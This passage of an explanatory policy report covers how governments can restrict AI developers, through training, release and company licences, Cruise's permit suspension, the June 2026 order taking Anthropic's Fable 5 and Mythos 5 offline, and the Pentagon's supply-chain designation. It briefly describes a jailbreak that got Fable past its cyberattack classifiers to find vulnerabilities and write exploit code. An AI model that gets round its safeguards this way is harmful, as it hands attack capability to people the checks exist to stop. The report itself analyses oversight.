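Withdrawing permission to train would leave a company's existing products on the market. The company would keep its revenue at first and then lose customers as rivals released better models. The growth cap on Wells Fargo worked similarly, but more slowly.

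Revoking permission to train raises two practical difficulties. *Certified Safe* counts all later fine-tuning as training, so a developer that lost its permission could not retrain a faulty model to repair it unless the regulator made an exception. The regulator also has to know that training is happening. A company could continue in secret or use a partly trained model for its own work, and *Certified Safe* lists this unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges for any approval system.

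### Permission to release one model

An aircraft maker needs a certificate for each type of plane, and a regulator could require the same for each AI model. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements during the model's training, and the developer would then run experiments to show that the model met them. Aviation rules are precise enough for this. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because its design was unusual. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models, or reliable experiments for everything that should be on it.

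In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block or reverse an AI model's release if the risks were unacceptable. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough, and that AI now needed something like aviation regulation. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He added that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airplanes.

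According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington. The FRONTIER Act, which includes emergency orders, followed six weeks later.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers lawmakers options that are more cautious than a full licensing system. A government agency could fine a developer for releasing a model without adequate protections. It could also bar the developer from releasing more models until it had corrected its violations and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. A ban on further releases would affect the whole company, since a missing safety report on one model could delay the next one.

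Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency, which lawmakers could adopt or leave out. One would require the agency to sue before imposing any of these remedies, with a faster route for imminent dangers. Another would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. It could act only if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

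That last restriction would give evaluators a lot of power. If a well-qualified evaluator with full access missed a danger, the agency could not block the model even if its own experts had spotted it. The NRC, by contrast, can order a reactor to shut down on its own judgment. Anthropic recognized that companies might look for lenient evaluators and suggested that the government rate them and assign the best ones at random.

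Critics see self-interest in the proposal. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that safety rules of this kind can protect established companies from competition, much as drug companies would benefit if they could design the approval process for generic drugs. Anthropic's thresholds address part of this objection. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. This would exempt small start-ups but not mid-sized rivals, which would find compliance harder to afford than Anthropic would. Developers that publish their weights have a stronger complaint, because they cannot recall a model if a regulator later reverses its decision.

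The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and lets the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less compute than that, even an emergency order would not cover it. Anthropic expected this problem and suggested that regulators might eventually define covered models by their capabilities.

A license that covers only release would not address the risks of unreleased models, however high its standards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that companies could misuse such models internally, or that the models could leak to adversaries. She also expected commercial pressure to rush any approval before release, and preferred regular checks, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. If a regulator withdrew permission to release a model, customers would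 lose access, but the developer could still use it to write code and help build its successor unless the license also covered internal use.

### Permission to operate at all

The broadest license would apply to the company itself. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To keep its license, a company would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. Congress never enacted the framework.

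Losing such a license would stop the company from training new models and running its old ones. For customers and investors, it would resemble the loss of a bank charter and would raise difficulties over successors and spending commitments. It would also take safe models off the market along with dangerous ones. For these reasons, a government would find this permission the hardest to withdraw.

A company that lost its license would still have its models' weights on its servers, and the engineers who guard them might be leaving. An AI licensing law would need to let officials take custody of the weights or have the company delete them, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take back nuclear material.

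None of these measures would do much about copies already outside the company. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training a version of LLaMA to imitate an OpenAI model. They later took down their demonstration but left the instructions for reproducing it online. The imitation was much weaker than the original, though it shows why the FRONTIER Act covers models trained on a suspended model's outputs. But the act binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would probably not reach a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

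| Measure | New training | Services already running | Weights already published or stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to train | Stops | Continue | Stay in circulation |
| Withdraw permission to release one model | Continues | That model's stop | Stay in circulation |
| Withdraw the company's license | Stops | All stop | Stay in circulation |
| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Can stop for the named model and its derivatives | That model's can stop | Mostly stay in circulation |

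### How Cruise lost its permits

California has already withdrawn permits from an AI company, the General Motors (GM) robotaxi subsidiary Cruise. Cruise needed permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a human at the wheel, and from its Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. On August 10, 2023, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

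On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and the DMV disagree about what happened at their meeting the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed it a video ending with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said that it played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. The law firm found no proof that Cruise had set out to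 deceive its regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars, effective immediately. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV could establish the second without determining how safe driverless cars are in general, which would have been much harder. The commission suspended the driverless taxi service the same day.

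Cruise could still test its cars in California with a human ready to take over, because the state issues a separate permit for that. An AI regulator that issued separate permits for testing and public release could end public access to a model while letting its developer keep testing fixes.

The suspension applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other state, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. By the end of the year its chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

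The financial penalties came later and were small by comparison. Cruise paid the commission $112,500 and the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. GM had reported a $732 million loss on Cruise for the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the collision, so the three penalties together equaled about six hours of losses at that rate.

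On December 10, 2024, GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California.

The suspension and the loss of trust probably brought forward GM's decision to stop funding Cruise, though GM might have made the same decision eventually. GM kept Cruise going for more than 13 months after the suspension and put in another $850 million in June 2024. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any regulator withdrawing a permit, so the cost of the technology was enough to drive out other carmakers. But Cruise lost a year in which it could have tried to keep up with its main competitor, Waymo, which kept its permits and was providing more than 150,000 paid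 rides a week across several cities by late 2024.

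## What happened when the United States ordered two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models. Anthropic had no permit to revoke, unlike Cruise, which California could suspend because it held permits. The department instead imposed a new license requirement, and within five hours nobody outside Anthropic could use either model.

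### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defending important computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic protected it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that could help a cyberattack.

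US officials had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had introduced in April. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Before Fable came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls.

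The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got around the safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies.

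The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Dario Amodei to say a letter was coming, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back when he realized the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

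The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept running.

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. They later resumed, and on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, while Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote he could change the list "at any time". On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring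 Fable to users worldwide on July 1.

### A license requirement made by letter

US export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Revealing it to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This would include revealing it to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, for example, but not to a permanent resident.

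BIS usually adds new controls by publishing a rule, but the June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which skips that step. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licenses. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter called for individual licenses. That is unworkable for a mass-market product. Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties. A willful violation of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

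The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that ground to restrict all foreign persons worldwide, including those in allied countries.

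The export rules fit a model's weights better than they fit the use of a model over the internet. If Anthropic emailed the weights file abroad or let a foreign employee copy it, it would be transferring technology in the ordinary sense. Fable's customers never received the weights; they sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters would hardly have needed the bill if BIS clearly had that power already.

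A control on the weights alone would therefore not have affected ordinary customers. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people who might have fixed the jailbreak.

The government could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions from Fable for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein considered this arguable, but it most naturally supports a ban on dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers.

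Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. No judge ruled on the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers.

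Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick, they asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One signer, Jay Obernolte, proposed the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

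### How serious was the jailbreak?

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous this was and about whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's version. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that a jailbroken Fable could work as a cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic refused because it put its product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

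In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to the company, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws Fable found were few, minor and already known. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

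Accounts also conflict on how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company heard nothing before Friday, June 12, when the department gave it 90 minutes. Politico reported that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, according to a summary in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

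The flaw looked slightly worse after June 30, when Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If those results are right, an attacker who had been relying on this jailbreak lost almost no capability because of the shutdown.

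The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong interest in that result. But about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the general point, writing to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

The government has published no comparable analysis. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, and referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first round of fixes as inadequate. Both statements could be true,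 since the best safeguards in the industry might still be weaker than the government wanted.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about the flaw itself. The two sides disagree about whether it refused a reasonable request, and the only public evidence on that question is their own accounts.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. The earlier dispute over who should have Mythos explains that better. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic as a supplier and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. But the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, which makes a grudge less likely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic was still treated more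 harshly, since it received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

### The terms of the bargain

In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list, which included earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and compute for government research.

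The company also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic's system passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Some of this only extended what Anthropic was already doing, since it had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years. The June 2 executive order had left such sharing voluntary, but Anthropic now risked losing its best models if it stopped. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

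The letter contained no criteria for making that judgment and no right to a hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret, so nobody outside the government and Anthropic can check whether they are being kept. By contrast, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let Peach Bottom restart, it published its evaluation of the operator's plan, which let outsiders compare the operator's conduct with its promises.

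### Customers, allies and investors

Customers lost Fable three days after it went on sale. Few can have come to depend on it by then, and customers could go back to the older Claude models, so the disruption was probably smaller than if an established model had been shut down. Companies that had already built Fable into their work found their contracts poorly suited to the situation. Spencer Fane explained that such contracts typically offer credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, and the 18-day shutdown fell in between.

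Foreign governments reacted sharply, even though the software they lost was only three days old. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing and British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". American technology companies feared that buyers would react the same way. One industry source predicted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI.

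Some foreign organizations remained excluded after the formal controls ended. The government's June 26 approval of Mythos 5 covered US organizations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners in Project Glasswing.

The effect on investors is harder to measure because Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on a stock exchange. The best available estimate comes from a forecasting company, in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It compared its forecasts from before the order with new ones made on June 18, while the models were offline:

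| Forecast | Before the order | June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Median market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low-end market value (10% chance of less) | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing before May 21, 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

FutureSearch attributed the small rise in its median estimate to SpaceX's successful listing, and the drop in its low-end estimate to the order. After Lutnick lifted the controls, FutureSearch's low-end estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgments, not market prices, but later events are consistent with them. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected in June.

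Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan reported, but the shutdown probably didn't cause this, because Fable was back on the quarter's first day. The lasting effect may be the risk of another shutdown. Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could significantly harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

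### An off switch without a rule

The order worked almost perfectly as incapacitation, removing two models from worldwide use in one evening without an inspector, a court or a vote in Congress. This was possible because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights and obeyed the order. The department had the most practical power over this kind of remote service, even though its legal claim was weakest there. The government would have a stronger legal claim over published weights, such as LLaMA's, but almost no practical power to remove them from use.

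Taking a model offline does not necessarily make people safer. If weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable did, hackers could use those instead, and the order mainly took a tool away from the defenders who used Mythos.

The order's value as a deterrent is more doubtful. A penalty deters when a firm knows what conduct will trigger it and can avoid that conduct. The government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. Releasing Fable was legal on June 9, and the license requirement came three days later. Other developers could not have learned from the letter how strong their safeguards had to be, especially since every AI model can probably be jailbroken to some degree.

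Developers could still learn to satisfy officials before a launch, and Kessler encouraged them to draw that lesson. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary process, he told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Consistent with this, on June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. OpenAI might have agreed without Anthropic's example, since it also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Either way, it was responding to pressure from officials rather than to a known penalty for a specific offense.

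The government may also find it easier to order a model offline next time. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer (2026) noted. If the company becomes able to sort customers by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer voters would have a reason to object.

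## What does exclusion from government contracts do to an AI developer?

The June export order cut off every user's access to two Anthropic models. Exclusion from government contracts is narrower, unless the government also makes its contractors choose between the developer and their government work. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would exclude Anthropic from its contracts and force its contractors to make that choice. A judge blocked the ban on contractors after 27 days, but Anthropic was still excluded from Pentagon contracts in November.

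### Ordinary debarment

Federal agencies normally exclude contractors under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. An official can debar a firm after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, bid-rigging or similar misconduct. Without a conviction or judgment, the official needs a preponderance of the evidence that the firm did something serious, such as willfully failing to perform a contract. The official can also debar a firm for any other conduct that casts serious doubt on whether it is a responsible supplier.

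The debarring official first sends the firm a notice of proposed debarment with the reasons. The firm has 30 days to reply, and it can get a hearing if it disputes important facts that no court has settled. It generally can't win new contracts while it waits for a decision. Suspension is faster and is used during an investigation. It requires only adequate evidence and an immediate need to act, and it normally ends after 12 months, or 18 at most, unless legal proceedings have begun.

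Debarment usually lasts no more than three years and applies to every agency in the executive branch. A debarred firm can normally finish the contracts it already has. An agency head can also waive the exclusion for a compelling reason, such as when no other company makes a part the agency needs.

Officials may debar a firm only to protect the government, and the regulation expressly forbids debarment as punishment, so they must judge whether the firm is trustworthy now. A company that has dismissed the culprits, repaid the money and tightened its controls can make a good case that it is, much as FirstEnergy's willingness to repair Davis-Besse protected its license. Many firms sign an administrative agreement with the agency, which lets them stay eligible for contracts if they accept conditions such as an outside monitor. Large contractors have often avoided debarment this way.

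A company that refuses the government's terms usually doesn't get the contract, but these rules don't treat the refusal as misconduct.

### Two faster routes

Debarment suits a contractor that has cheated, but it is a poor defense against a supplier that might be working for a foreign spy agency. Congress has passed two laws for that situation. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, from 2011, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and for commanding troops. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly.

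| | Debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Fraud, serious breach of contract or similar misconduct | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate an information technology product |
| Chance to reply first | 30 days, usually without new contracts in the meantime | None required by the statute | 30 days, unless the agency finds an urgent need to act |
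| What the firm loses | New contracts across the government | Pentagon work involving national security systems | Information technology work for the agency that acts |
| Length | Usually up to three years | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Under section 3252, the secretary of defense must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. These steps replace the firm's chance to defend itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says Congress probably saw little need to give firms that chance because it had mainly foreign enemies in mind, who generally have no constitutional right to it.

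Section 4713 gives the firm more procedural protections, but an agency can postpone all of them by declaring an emergency. The firm has 60 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

An exclusion under section 4713 also extends down the supply chain. A standard clause requires contractors to check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months and to require the same of all their subcontractors, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Ordinary debarment is less strict about subcontracts. It stops other contractors from giving the firm subcontracts above $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf products.

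### The dispute over two uses

Until the fall of 2025, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It had used Claude since 2024, granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It then asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term letting the military use Claude "for all lawful uses".

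Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written with the surveillance that AI makes possible in mind. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

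The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which news reports identified as Palantir's use of it in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before any sanction that the company did not object to that use.

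Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, made the Pentagon's case more carefully than the Pentagon had. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but stressed the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another supplier, because a commander planning an operation needs to know in advance that the software will be available.

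Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could move to a competitor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. But at a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He added that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

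### From two social media posts to two designations

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

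Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Claude, and the commission told staff that its use was "strictly prohibited". None of them had reported a security problem with it.

Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Pentagon was fighting a war at the time and needed Claude while it found a replacement.

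Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under section 4713. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the two directives and the section 3252 designation. The government then told the court it had removed the labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026).

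On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under section 4713. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). After the ruling, contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it for everything else, and other agencies could still buy it, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

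### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had stretched section 3252 far beyond its meaning.

Section 3252 requires a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code, but not a company's open arguments about a contract. She found no evidence that Anthropic had ever interfered with a military system or planned to.

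The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic replied with detailed evidence that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Within a week Michael had dropped the claim about interference during an operation, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

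Lin noted that any software supplier could do the same. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, a judgment it based largely on what the company had told the press.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He asserted that no milder measures were available, but nothing in his department's record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

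The ban on all commercial dealings was the easiest part of the case, because government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. They argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, but they would not agree to an order against enforcing the ban. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban informally, by quietly declining to renew the contracts of companies that ignored it.

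Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

### The appeals court's ruling

A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a site that follows AI litigation, quotes both the majority and the dissent at length.

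The majority started with the text of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. It held that this definition requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, and the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

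Anthropic answered that it has no "kill switch" for an installed model. Katsas replied that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, each of which Anthropic trains. The majority also thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every contractor's every use of Claude to see whether a milder measure would be enough.

Hegseth had claimed urgency and given Anthropic no chance to reply before the designation. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. On free speech, the judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But they found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, not for its opinions.

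Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deceit because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not aim the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also said the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat itself.

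On the text alone, both readings are defensible. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which favors the majority, but Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats that worried it.

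Every developer shapes its models through training, and nobody can fully predict how any of them will behave. At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability and control over training are enough under the majority's reading, an agency could designate any AI supplier that limits how the government uses its models.

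### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. An openly stubborn supplier might well fall under a law about any person who manipulates a product but not under one about adversaries.

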